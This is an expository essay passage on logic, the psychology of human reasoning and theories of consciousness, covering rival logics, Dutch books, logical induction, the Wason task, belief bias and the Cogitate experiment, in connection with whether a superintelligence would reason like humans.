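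No sensible doctor draws this conclusion. In a system that Graham Priest published in 1979, a statement can be true, false, or both, and an inference is valid if it never leads from premises that are at least true to a conclusion that is only false. If line 1 is both true and false, then so is line 2. Line 3 is at least true because its first half is, but line 4 is only false, so the last step is invalid. Modus ponens fails for the same reason if "if P then Q" means no more than "not P or Q", so logicians who like this approach usually add a stronger "if".

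**Quantum logic** gives up the distributive law, which lets us go from "P and (Q or R)" to "(P and Q) or (P and R)". A physicist can measure an electron's spin along any direction and will always get one of two results, which are up or down for a vertical measurement and left or right for a horizontal one. An electron with spin up is certain to give "up" in a vertical measurement but is equally likely to give "left" or "right" in a horizontal one. According to quantum theory, no electron is in a state that makes the results of both measurements certain.

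Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a logic for such cases in 1936. In a simplified picture, each possible state is a direction on a sheet of paper, and "spin up" (P), "spin left" (Q) and "spin right" (R) are three lines through the center. A statement is true if the electron's state lies on its line. "A and B" is the part that A and B share. "A or B" is the smallest point, line or sheet that contains both.

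Together, the lines for Q and R span the whole sheet, so "Q or R" is true of every electron, and the premise, "P and (Q or R)", is true of an electron with spin up. But the line for P meets each of the other two lines only at the center point, which is not a possible state. Joining these two intersections with "or" gives only the center point again, so the conclusion, "(P and Q) or (P and R)", is never true.

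Putnam argued in 1968 that quantum mechanics had refuted classical logic, much as relativity had refuted the old geometry of space. Most physicists disagreed, and they still calculate with ordinary mathematics, whose proofs use the distributive law. Even the explanation with lines on paper relies on ordinary logic.

Quine's slogan that to change the logic is to change the subject fits quantum logic well, because an "or" statement there can be true when neither half is, so "or" doesn't have its classical meaning. The slogan also fits intuitionistic logic, which defines "not" in terms of proof. It fits paraconsistent logic less well, because Priest holds that he means the same by "not" as everybody else and that classical logicians are wrong about how it behaves.

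Travis, following Putnam, describes a case from physics in which a definition changed but the subject stayed the same. In Newton's mechanics, momentum is mass times velocity. Relativity multiplies this by a factor that is very close to 1 at everyday speeds but reaches 1.25 at 60% of the speed of light. It seems best to say that Newton and Einstein were talking about the same physical quantity and that Newton's formula for it was wrong. If his formula had fixed what "momentum" meant, there would be no such thing as momentum, and Einstein would have been talking about something else. The notion of momentum had several strands, and one of them had to be given up. Travis believes that truth has several strands too, so he agrees with Putnam that nothing guarantees that logic will never need revision.

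This is a good reason not to treat Quine's slogan as a proof. But physicists could give up Newton's formula only because they kept so much else, and the same is true of logicians who give up a classical law. Priest accepts that most contradictions are simply false, so he keeps the principle that Putnam once considered safe. Spinelli observes that classical and intuitionistic logicians don't seriously believe the other side has stopped thinking logically.

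### Classical proofs inside intuitionistic logic

For intuitionistic logic, we can show exactly how two reasoners with different laws could follow each other. In 1933 Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently found a way to translate every classical proof into an intuitionistic one. With ¬ for "not", the rules are:

- A simple statement P becomes ¬¬P.
- "A or B" becomes ¬(¬A and ¬B), with A and B translated first.
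- "Some x is F" becomes "not every x is ¬F", with F translated first.
- "And", "not", "if" and "every" stay as they are.

A statement has a classical proof if and only if its translation into intuitionistic logic has an intuitionistic proof. For example, the classical inference from ¬¬P to P becomes an inference from ¬¬¬¬P to ¬¬P. Intuitionists accept the translated inference because three negations reduce to one in their logic.

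Intuitionists also reject the law that every statement is either true or false, "P or ¬P". In translation, P becomes ¬¬P, and ¬P becomes ¬¬¬P. The rule for "or" then gives ¬(¬¬¬P and ¬¬¬¬P). The second part inside the brackets negates the first, so the formula only denies that a statement and its negation are both true, which intuitionists also accept.

Spinelli mentions a simpler version, in which a statement has a classical proof exactly when its double negation has an intuitionistic one. This is correct for statements built from "and", "or", "not" and "if", but it can fail for statements that use "every", so Gödel and Gentzen needed their longer list of rules.

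An intuitionistic machine could therefore follow any proof in a human textbook by reading it as a proof about what nobody can refute. Gödel also proposed a translation in the other direction, at least for logic without "every" and "some", that turns intuitionistic statements into classical statements about what is provable. Many mathematicians already use Rocq, a proof-checking program based on an intuitionistic system.

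People invented all three of these rival logics, and students can learn any of them from a textbook, so using one would not by itself make a superintelligence incomprehensible. A superintelligence might use a logic that nobody has thought of yet, but if it ran on ordinary chips, a person could in principle still check each step against that logic's rules.

### Whether success forces coherence

Some people expect any very capable agent to obey the laws of logic and probability, whatever its origin, because an agent that broke them would keep losing. The standard argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. It goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s.

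Suppose an agent is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it won't. In this argument, being 60% sure of something means regarding 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it is true. The agent buys a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain for a total of 1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent gets 1.00 back and loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. An agent that was 40% sure of each would be willing to sell both tickets for a total of 0.80 and would then have to pay out 1.00. A bookmaker can't guarantee a profit this way from an agent whose two percentages add up to 100.

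An agent that refuses to bet still takes risks that resemble bets whenever it acts under uncertainty, such as paying for a marquee in case it rains. If its beliefs are incoherent, some situations can therefore leave it worse off, even without a bookmaker.

However, the argument assumes classical logic, in which exactly one ticket wins. If each ticket paid only when someone had proved its side, as an intuitionist might prefer, neither ticket might ever pay for some statements. An agent that was 40% sure of each side would then not be certain to lose money by selling both. If some statements could be both true and false, both tickets might pay, and the agent that spent 1.20 could get 2.00 back. So the argument can show that an agent's beliefs should fit its logic, but not which logic it should use.

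Coherence also leaves open how the agent reasons. One forecaster might study pressure maps while another counts frogs, and both could arrive at 70% for rain and 30% for no rain. Coherence doesn't require sensible beliefs either, since someone who is 99% sure that the moon is hollow and 1% sure that it isn't can't lose to a Dutch book made of bets on those two claims.

### Reasoners that can't see every consequence

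No finite reasoner can be perfectly coherent, because the laws of probability require complete certainty about every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. The definition of pi determines whether its trillion-trillionth decimal digit is a seven, so a perfectly coherent agent would give that claim a probability of 0 or 1. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would more sensibly say 10%.

Even checking whether one's beliefs are consistent can be too much work. Three hundred yes-or-no statements have 2^300 possible combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Programs use much better methods than checking every combination, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. A superintelligence would have to take shortcuts too, though they might differ from ours.

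In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues modeled good reasoning under this limit as a stock market for mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's degree of belief. While trading continues, a slow, reliable process keeps proving theorems. The traders are all the strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

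If the market kept pricing both sides of one statement after another at 0.60, like the agent that is 60% sure of both, a trader could sell both shares each time for a total of 1.20 and owe only 1.00 when the answer came out. The profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't make this mistake forever. Similarly, if no fast strategy can find a pattern in the decimals of pi, the price of "this digit is a seven" has to settle at about 0.10 for digits that nobody has calculated yet.

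Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a market is possible by describing a program that runs it. Every day the program simulates a growing number of traders, adds up what they would buy and sell at any given prices, and looks for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. They also proved that the prices become fully coherent in the long run, and that theorems often reach high prices long before the slow process proves them.

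These guarantees apply only in the long run. On any particular day the prices may be incoherent, and there is no limit on how long a particular error can last. The program is also far too slow for practical use. The definition covers only what the reasoner comes to believe, so programs that reason by different steps could all satisfy it.

### Why logic is not a theory of reasoning

The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave a more general reason why the laws of logic don't determine a procedure for reasoning. In *Change in View* (1986), he argued that logic is about which statements follow from which, while reasoning is about changing one's beliefs, and that people often confuse the two.

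Suppose a man believes that Maria is either at home or in the office, and then learns that she isn't in the office. It follows that she is at home. Aeon's *More than argument, logic is the very structure of reality* uses this example to explain that logic can settle only how the statements about Maria are connected, not where she is. If the man knows that her house is empty, he should give up one of his premises instead of concluding that she is at home. Perhaps she has gone to the dentist. Logic rules out keeping all three beliefs, but it doesn't determine which one to drop.

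The laws of logic don't determine which conclusions are worth drawing. "Maria is at home" implies "Maria is at home or Paris is in Peru", "Maria is at home or Paris is in Chile", and so on without end. Someone who kept drawing these conclusions would break no law of logic but would never get anything done. A mind has to decide what to think about next, what to ignore and when to stop, and minds that accept the same laws can do this in very different ways.

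Harman's distinction is compatible with Frege's view that logic prescribes how we ought to think only in the sense that any truth does. It also explains how reasoning can be logical and still seem inhuman. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle whether it is possible to color every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same color. It is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet every step follows ordinary classical logic.

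## What is known about how humans reason

Logic doesn't determine which steps a reasoner takes, so psychologists have used experiments for more than a century to find out how people get from premises to conclusions. Much of what they have learned comes from small puzzles that most people get wrong.

### Four cards

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the most famous of these puzzles in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Someone claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to check?

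The answer is the A and the 7. Only a vowel with an odd number on its back can break the rule, so either of those cards might break it. Turning over the 4 is pointless because the rule allows any letter to go with an even number. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students Wason tested gave the right answer, while 46% chose the A and the 4, and 33% chose the A alone.

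In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a version of the Wason selection task about drinking. Each card stood for a person, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the visible sides showed beer, cola, 22 and 16. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Almost three-quarters of the students correctly chose to turn over the beer and the 16, although the rule has the same logical form as the one in the version with letters and numbers.

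*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined the results of 228 experiments that used such cards. The correct choice made up 19% of selections for abstract rules, 29% for rules about everyday matters such as travel, and 64% for rules about what people may or must do. These figures leave out everyone who chose an unusual combination of cards, so the true success rates are lower.

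In the letters-and-numbers version of the Wason selection task, people have to find out whether a rule is true, whereas in the drinking version they take the rule for granted and look for somebody who is breaking it. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the improvement in the drinking version comes from this change of task and how much from familiarity with the rule.

### Cigarettes and addiction

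Another series of experiments used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three categories. One pair of premises was:

1. No addictive things are inexpensive.
2. Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

If no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because both premises would still be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. But the second conclusion is obviously true, while the first is hard to believe.

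Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students arguments of this type, usually within a short news-style passage. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and decide whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how many accepted the conclusion in each of three experiments.

| Argument | First experiment (24 students) | Second (64 students) | Third (32 students) |
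|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions twice as often as valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Psychologists call this belief bias. It persisted in the third experiment, where the instructions put more stress on answering "yes" only if the conclusion followed. But logic also affected their answers. When the conclusions were unbelievable, students accepted valid arguments far more often than invalid ones.

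In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Those who accepted one were hardly more likely than the rest to accept the other, so the students did not simply divide into logical and illogical people. Logic and belief both seem to influence the same person, and either can determine the answer.

The first experiment also seems to show that people reason better when they dislike a conclusion. They accepted unbelievable conclusions 38 percentage points more often when the argument was valid, but validity made no difference for believable ones. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with data from 22 studies and 993 people. It found that a believable conclusion generally made people more willing to answer "valid" but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, though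 this may vary with a person's reasoning ability. Belief may therefore mostly influence the final answer rather than the reasoning before it.

In both kinds of puzzle, people respond to the content of an argument as well as its form. Validity depends on form alone, so a reasoner who followed only the laws of logic would do as well on a rule about vowels as on a rule about beer.

### Three explanations of one mistake

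Psychologists agree far more about these results than about what causes them. The main theories differ on how someone who hears the premises about addictive things and cigarettes judges the invalid conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes".

Martin Braine and Lance Rips proposed that the mind contains **mental rules**, similar to modus ponens, that apply to a premise's form regardless of its content. A reasoner might pick one of the inexpensive cigarettes and call it c. If c were addictive, it couldn't be inexpensive. But c is inexpensive, so it isn't addictive. This proves that some cigarettes are not addictive. No rule leads from there to the conclusion about addictive things, so the reasoner should reject it. The theory explains why people find longer proofs harder, since each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. But it doesn't explain why 92% of the students accepted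 the invalid conclusion without a further assumption, such as that people who can't find a proof fall back on what they believe.

Philip Johnson-Laird thinks that people imagine examples instead, which he calls **mental models**. Someone might picture two expensive addictive things, say bottles of whisky, next to a cheap cigarette. Both premises are true in this scene, and so is the conclusion. To find the mistake, the person has to picture another scene, in which the expensive addictive things are cigarettes too. Trippas and colleagues explain that, according to this theory, people look for a second scene mainly when they find the conclusion hard to believe. The theory accounts well for the gap between 92% and 8% on invalid arguments, but less well for the results on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. No scene can refute those arguments, so people who search carefully should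 accept them, but more than half of the students in the first experiment did not.

According to Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, everyday reasoning is **probabilistic**. People rarely have certain premises outside a laboratory, so they have learned to look for conclusions that are likely to be true. On this account, "no addictive things are inexpensive" means that the probability of an addictive thing being inexpensive is zero, and "some cigarettes are inexpensive" means that the probability for cigarettes is above zero. People then use shortcuts, such as giving the conclusion the same form as the less informative premise. Oaksford and Chater count "no" as less informative than "some", because two categories picked at random seldom overlap and a "no" statement about them is usually true. The shortcut therefore suggests "no addictive things are cigarettes", and anyone who accepts that will also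 accept the weaker "some addictive things are not cigarettes", which is the students' mistake. But the shortcut would also favor the invalid conclusions that only 8% accepted, so the explanation must also include what people already know about cigarettes. A probabilistic theory can easily allow for this, because prior beliefs normally affect how likely a conclusion is.

Oaksford and Chater also defended the people who turn over the 4 in Wason's puzzle. Suppose a doctor suspects that everyone who eats a certain mushroom gets a rash. Asking patients with a rash what they ate is usually more useful than asking people without one, because nearly all of those people never ate the mushroom. Choosing the 4 is like asking the patients with a rash. This works well when a rule covers a large population and the things it mentions are rare, but it fails when the rule covers only four cards.

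### Fast and slow thinking

Many psychologists believe that people reason in two ways, a view known as dual-process theory, and that one of the two might cause most of the mistakes. Evans's *In two minds* describes System 1 as a set of automatic processes that evolved long ago and that people share with other animals. System 2 is recent and distinctively human. It makes abstract and hypothetical thinking possible, but it is limited by working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. The usual explanation of belief bias is that System 1 quickly supplies the believable answer, and System 2 has to work to replace it with the logical one.

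Evans and Stanovich (2013) defended dual-process theories against several critics, including Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, who argue that intuition and deliberation both follow rules and therefore don't differ in kind.

In 2023, the psychologist Wim De Neys raised a different problem with the idea that only slow thinking can work out the logical answer. People would need some way to know when to start thinking slowly. A conflict between logic and belief would be a good signal, but nobody could notice the conflict without already having some idea of the logical answer. De Neys concluded that intuition must often supply that answer too. In his model, fast thinking can produce several answers at once. If two of them are about equally strong, the person feels uncertain and deliberates until one is clearly stronger.

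The best evidence that people can reason correctly by intuition comes from experiments in which they answer twice, first under time pressure while holding something else in memory, and then without either constraint. Those who end up with the right answer have usually given it the first time. Logic can also affect people's judgments when they are supposed to ignore it. *When fast logic meets slow belief* reports experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion was believable. On moderately difficult problems, the conclusion's validity interfered with this judgment as much as believability interfered with judgments of validity. Thompson et al. (2018) found a similar effect with statistics, but only in people with high cognitive capacity, for whom probabilities may be more intuitive than stereotypes. These people may have practiced some kinds of reasoning until they became automatic.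 If so, the line between fast and slow thinking depends partly on a person's history and isn't a fixed feature of the human mind.

### Why different hardware favors different procedures

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths approach human reasoning by asking which procedure would be best for a brain with limited time and computing power. They call this resource-rational analysis. Of all the procedures h that the hardware can run, the best is the one with the highest value of

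E[U(h)] − C(h)

where E[U(h)] is how much its results are worth on average and C(h) is the cost of running it.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points, and we deduct 0.2 points for each second of thinking. A quick glance takes one second and is right 80% of the time, so it earns 8 − 0.2 = 7.8 points on average. A thorough check takes 20 seconds and is right 99% of the time, so it earns 9.9 − 4 = 5.9. A sensible person therefore glances. The two procedures would be equally good if the deduction were 0.1 points per second. A machine that ran both procedures a thousand times faster would earn almost 8 points from the glance and almost 9.9 from the check, so it should check. Neither reasoner is making a mistake, even though the problem and the value of the answer are the same for both.

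Resource-rational explanations treat human habits of reasoning as good uses of limited time and computing power. They give a reason to expect that a machine with different constraints would use different procedures, even if it started with human ones. A sped-up brain emulation would have human habits at first, but some of them would no longer be worth keeping. Machines need shortcuts too, though, and the best shortcut may sometimes be the one people already use. Resource-rational explanations are also easy to invent, because a psychologist who is free to choose the constraints can make almost any habit look optimal. Such an explanation is convincing only if there is independent evidence of the constraints.

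Griffiths's 2026 book *The Laws of Thought* covers the ways in which AI systems still differ from human minds, according to New Books Network's *Tom Griffiths, "The Laws of Thought"*. In an interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 233 Tom Griffiths*, he says that constraints on people's lives, their brains and their capacity to communicate shape what humans can do. Machines face different constraints. A person has to learn from one lifetime of experience, while a language model can train on more text than anyone could read. A company can add chips to a data center, but nobody can add neurons to a brain in the same way. People have to pass on what they know through speech and writing, whereas engineers can copy a network's weights exactly. Griffiths also says that researchers are still working out how people's minds implement their abilities and how this differs from the way AI systems do it.

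### Reasoning without language

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that people do not reason in words, contrary to what many philosophers have thought. If people did reason in words, human writing would be a fairly direct record of their reasoning, and a language model would have good material to learn it from.

Strong evidence that people can reason without language comes from severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke or other brain damage. Some patients can neither put their thoughts into sentences nor understand other people's, yet they can solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, and work out what someone else believes. Some can also do formal logic. Brain scans of healthy people fit this pattern. A network of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, responds strongly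 when people read, listen, speak or write. It is largely inactive while they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code, which activate other areas. Conversely, people with certain genetic conditions, such as Williams syndrome, have nearly typical language but an intellectual disability.

Adults with aphasia learned to speak before they lost the ability, so language might still be necessary for learning to reason. Deaf children whose parents don't know sign language provide evidence on this, because some of them spend years of childhood with little or no language. They fall behind in some kinds of reasoning, but they can still learn mathematics and reason about chains of causes. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that someone may yet discover a form of thought that needs language, though none tested so far does.

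Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, replies that language creates thoughts, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. His argument from aesthetics and linguistic theory doesn't explain how patients who have lost most of their language can still reason. But their ability to reason doesn't show what form their thoughts take. The brain might use an internal code with its own grammar, separate from English or Chinese, and Fedorenko and colleagues list this as an open question.

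If this view of language is right, human writing mostly records the results of reasoning, in a form that suits readers. It may leave out many of the steps that produced those results, and a network could not copy the missing steps from the text.

### Infants, apes and parrots

One simple inference seems to need no language. If a toy is in one of two boxes and the first is empty, it must be in the second. Logicians call this a disjunctive syllogism: P or Q; not P; therefore Q.

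In 2018, Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed animated scenes to infants aged 12 and 19 months. Two objects with identical tops went behind a screen, and a cup scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible. When the other object came out from behind the screen, an infant who could reason by elimination would know what was in the cup. The infants looked longer if the cup turned out to contain the wrong object. Their pupils also widened when they had to make the inference, which suggests they were working something out before they saw the result.

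However, an infant could pass this test without any grasp of "or" or "not". It might guess which object is in the cup and correct the guess when that object appears elsewhere. In 2016, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey published a harder test. They hid one sticker in cup A or B and another in C or D, then showed the child that A was empty. B was now certain to contain a sticker, while C and D each had an even chance. Children aged three to five tended to choose B, but those aged two and a half did not. If 12-month-olds already understand the inference, it is hard to see why children more than a year older fail this test, unless four cups are too many for them to track.

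When great apes see that one of two cups is empty, they often choose the other. Baboons and a grey parrot named Griffin have passed versions of the test with four cups. Fedorenko and colleagues also cite impressive problem-solving in crows, elephants and octopus relatives. We can't tell from the behavior alone whether a parrot uses anything like a logical rule, but birds and primates can arrive at the same elementary inferences despite having very different brains. Some agreement between people and machines would therefore not be surprising, even if they had nothing else in common.

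### Whether reasoning varies between cultures

Nearly all the students in the classic experiments lived in rich Western countries, so their reasoning habits may not be typical. Some of the strongest evidence of variation comes from Central Asia, where the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied villagers in the early 1930s. He told them that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what color the bears there were. Many villagers with no schooling refused to answer because they had never been to Novaya Zemlya. Those with even a little schooling usually said the bears were white.

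Educated groups may also differ in how they reason. Ara Norenzayan and colleagues reported in 2002 that the believability of a conclusion influenced Korean students more than American ones when they judged valid arguments. The two groups did about equally well when the arguments were abstract. In 2005, Sara Unsworth and Douglas Medin questioned whether the data showed a cultural difference in belief bias.

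Luria's results don't show that the villagers had a different logic. Someone who says "I talk only about what I have seen, and I haven't seen those bears, so I can't tell you" has drawn a valid conclusion from their own premise. The villagers were unwilling to reason from a stranger's premises, which schools teach people to do. In a 2005 study, Maria Dias and colleagues tested this explanation with adults in Brazil who had little or no schooling. The adults reasoned better from unfamiliar premises when the experimenter set the story on another planet.

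People in very different places also perform similarly on Wason's puzzle. In 2002, Lawrence Sugiyama and colleagues reported that Shiwiar people in the Ecuadorian Amazon were about as good as Harvard students at spotting who might be cheating on a social rule. *The Brain Structure and Intrinsic Characters of Falsification Thinking* notes that researchers have found low scores on the abstract version across many times and places. Schooling affects which premises people will reason from, and culture may affect how much weight they give to their beliefs, but nobody has found a community that rejects modus ponens.

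### What a machine would have to match

Predicting that a superintelligence will reason with the same structure as people, only faster, requires a description of that structure, and psychologists don't yet have one that most researchers accept. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of Wason's four-card task alone, a number they called "embarrassing for cognitive science" after half a century of research.

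Ragni and colleagues tried to reduce the number of theories of Wason's selection task. Several theories assume that people decide about each card separately, so they examined a study with 351 participants and measured how predictable the combinations of cards were. They then simulated the experiment 10,000 times, with each card chosen independently. The real combinations were more predictable than those in any of the simulations, and the other experiments showed the same tendency. This counted against every theory that treats the choices as independent. Only two of the remaining theories predicted how often people would choose each combination, and the one that Johnson-Laird had published with Wason in 1970 fit better. Critics replied that this model often fails to fit the data and that different settings of it can make the same predictions. In an abstract that *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask*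 (2020) reproduces, the critics concluded that psychologists are "still far from a much-needed theoretical winnowing".

Which machines count as reasoning like humans depends on which theory of human reasoning is right. A program that represents scenes and searches them for counterexamples reasons as people do if Johnson-Laird is right, but not if Rips is. People's own accounts of their reasoning can't settle which theory is right, because people may invent a justification afterwards.

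Researchers can still compare patterns of success and failure, and *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* makes this comparison for AI. Such a test is better at revealing differences than at proving similarity. A machine that solved the Wason selection task as easily when it was about vowels as when it was about beer would differ from most people, whichever theory of human reasoning is right. But a machine that made all the human mistakes might still be reasoning by a different process.

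## What is known about consciousness, and whether it bears on reasoning

Anyone who has puzzled over a syllogism knows what it is like to reason, but nobody can explain why it is like anything at all. Some people conclude that nobody can say how a superintelligence would reason either, because its inner life might be nothing like ours or might not exist. Their argument needs three premises:

1. Nobody understands human consciousness.
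2. Human reasoning depends on consciousness.
3. If nobody understands something that human reasoning depends on, nobody can say how another mind would reason.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the third premise, which people rarely state. "Consciousness" must also mean the same thing throughout the argument. The main mystery is phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, but reasoning more obviously depends on access consciousness, the availability of information. Someone uses the word in two senses if they accept the first premise because experience is mysterious and the second because nobody can reason from information they can't access.

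### Four theories

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory. He thought of the brain as a collection of specialized systems that mostly work separately and unconsciously on tasks such as recognizing faces or keeping one's balance. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace and the brain broadcasts it to all of these systems at once. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, gives the example of a distant car horn. When someone is absorbed in a book, her auditory system registers the sound, but on this theory she isn't conscious of it until it enters the workspace and she can think about it, mention it and remember it.

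Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, equates consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole. Phi measures how much of this power the network would lose if it were split into parts. According to higher-order theories, a perception becomes conscious when the mind also represents itself as having that perception. According to recurrent processing theory, signals traveling forward from the eyes produce no experience until later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones.

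Supporters of these theories disagree about whether consciousness helps people reason. On the workspace theory, to be conscious of something is to have it available for reasoning and other uses. On integrated information theory, two systems could do exactly the same things even if only one were conscious. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out that any network with loops has a counterpart without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, at least over a limited time. The network without loops would have a phi of zero. Doerig and colleagues considered this a reason to reject the theory. If the theory is right, though, nobody could tell from a machine's reasoning whether it has experiences.

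### The Cogitate test

The Cogitate Consortium, a research group, tested the workspace theory and integrated information theory against each other and reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of both theories helped plan the experiment and agreed in advance which results would count as failures, while neutral teams collected and analyzed the data. Of the 256 participants, 120 had brain scans that tracked blood flow, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

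Participants saw pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. They watched for two targets at a time, such as one particular face and one particular object. In that case, the letters and letter-like shapes, which made up half of the pictures, were irrelevant to the task. Every picture was easy to see, so neither side could blame a failed prediction on a faint image. The predictions focused on the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and on areas at the back of the brain.

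| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity show what the person sees? | The prefrontal cortex must be involved | The back of the brain is enough | Both areas showed the kind of picture, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | Prefrontal activity surges at the start and again at the end | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responded only at the start, while some activity at the back lasted |
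| Which areas synchronize? | The prefrontal cortex and areas that recognize the picture, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The planned analysis supported neither prediction |

In the patients with electrodes, a computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the brain, and with about 70% accuracy using prefrontal activity. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

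The biggest problem for the workspace theory is the missing surge of activity when an image disappears. When a face is replaced by a blank screen, the person's experience changes, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, though the same analysis found it at ten electrodes elsewhere. The main problem for integrated information theory is the missing synchronization, because its supporters believe that connections between areas help determine what a person experiences. This evidence is weaker, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the connections should have appeared. An exploratory analysis with a different measure did find brief links to the prefrontal cortex, as the workspace theory predicts.

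Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They tested claims about where in the brain consciousness arises, which a theorist could change while keeping the theory's central idea. They also never compared pictures people saw with pictures they missed, so critics can say the experiment tracked the processing of pictures in general. The dispute started well before the paper came out. In September 2023, a few months after the first results became public, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Other scientists, including some who rejected the theory, objected to the label. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of the workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, as described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal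 workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

The first premise is therefore true of experience. No theory of experience has general support, and the two tested most thoroughly both made important predictions that were wrong.

### What the brain does without awareness

Researchers have established a good deal about what people can do with information they are not aware of. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described D.B., a man who was blind in half of his visual field after surgeons removed part of his visual cortex. He said he saw nothing there, but when the researchers persuaded him to guess, he could point to lights and tell an X from an O far better than chance. Weiskrantz called this blindsight.

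Psychologists can produce something similar in healthy people by masking, which means showing a word or number for a few hundredths of a second, with other images just before and after it. People report seeing only the other images. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* describes experiments in which people judged whether a visible number was larger or smaller than 5. They answered faster if a masked number before it was on the same side of 5. This happened even when one number was a digit and the other a written word, so their brains must have worked out what the unseen number meant.

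Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the brain-based version of workspace theory, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that an unseen image causes activity in specialized brain areas that soon dies away. If the person consciously sees the image, activity suddenly spreads through much of the brain about a quarter of a second after the image appears. They call this ignition. An image right at the threshold of visibility sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't, and intermediate responses are rare.

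Some tasks also seem to require awareness. In one test, people repeatedly hear four identical tones followed by a different one. The brain reacts to the different tone even in sleep or coma. But someone who has learned the whole sequence expects that tone and is surprised when all five are the same, and Dehaene and Naccache say this surprise depends on consciousness. They make a similar claim about learning that a sound predicts a puff of air to the eye. People can learn this unconsciously when the sound and the puff overlap, but they need awareness when a gap of a second or two separates them.

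### Unconscious arithmetic

Recognizing a number is not yet reasoning, but in 2012 Asael Sklar, Ran Hassin and colleagues claimed that people can also do arithmetic unconsciously. They used continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing colored patterns shown to one eye can keep a faint, steady image shown to the other out of awareness for seconds. The image was a problem such as 9 − 3 − 4. Participants then had to read aloud a visible number, and they were slightly faster when it was the correct answer. The effect appeared for subtraction but not for addition.

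Hassin later argued that unconscious processes can carry out every basic function that conscious ones can. According to *Definitely maybe*, he and his colleagues chose reading and arithmetic because these seem to need consciousness almost by definition, so success would have been strong evidence for his view. The result was widely accepted for a time, and a 2013 review, *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals*, listed arithmetic among many abilities that may not require conscious perception.

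*Regressive research* points out that only three of Sklar and colleagues' nine experiments objectively tested whether people could see the hidden image, and that keeping only the participants who fail such a test, as researchers often do, can let in some who partly saw it. Suppose someone glimpses the image one time in five and otherwise guesses between two answers. This person gets 60% right on average, but has about a one in six chance of getting half or fewer right on a 32-question test. If researchers kept everyone who scored that low, the people who could partly see the sums could produce the whole effect.

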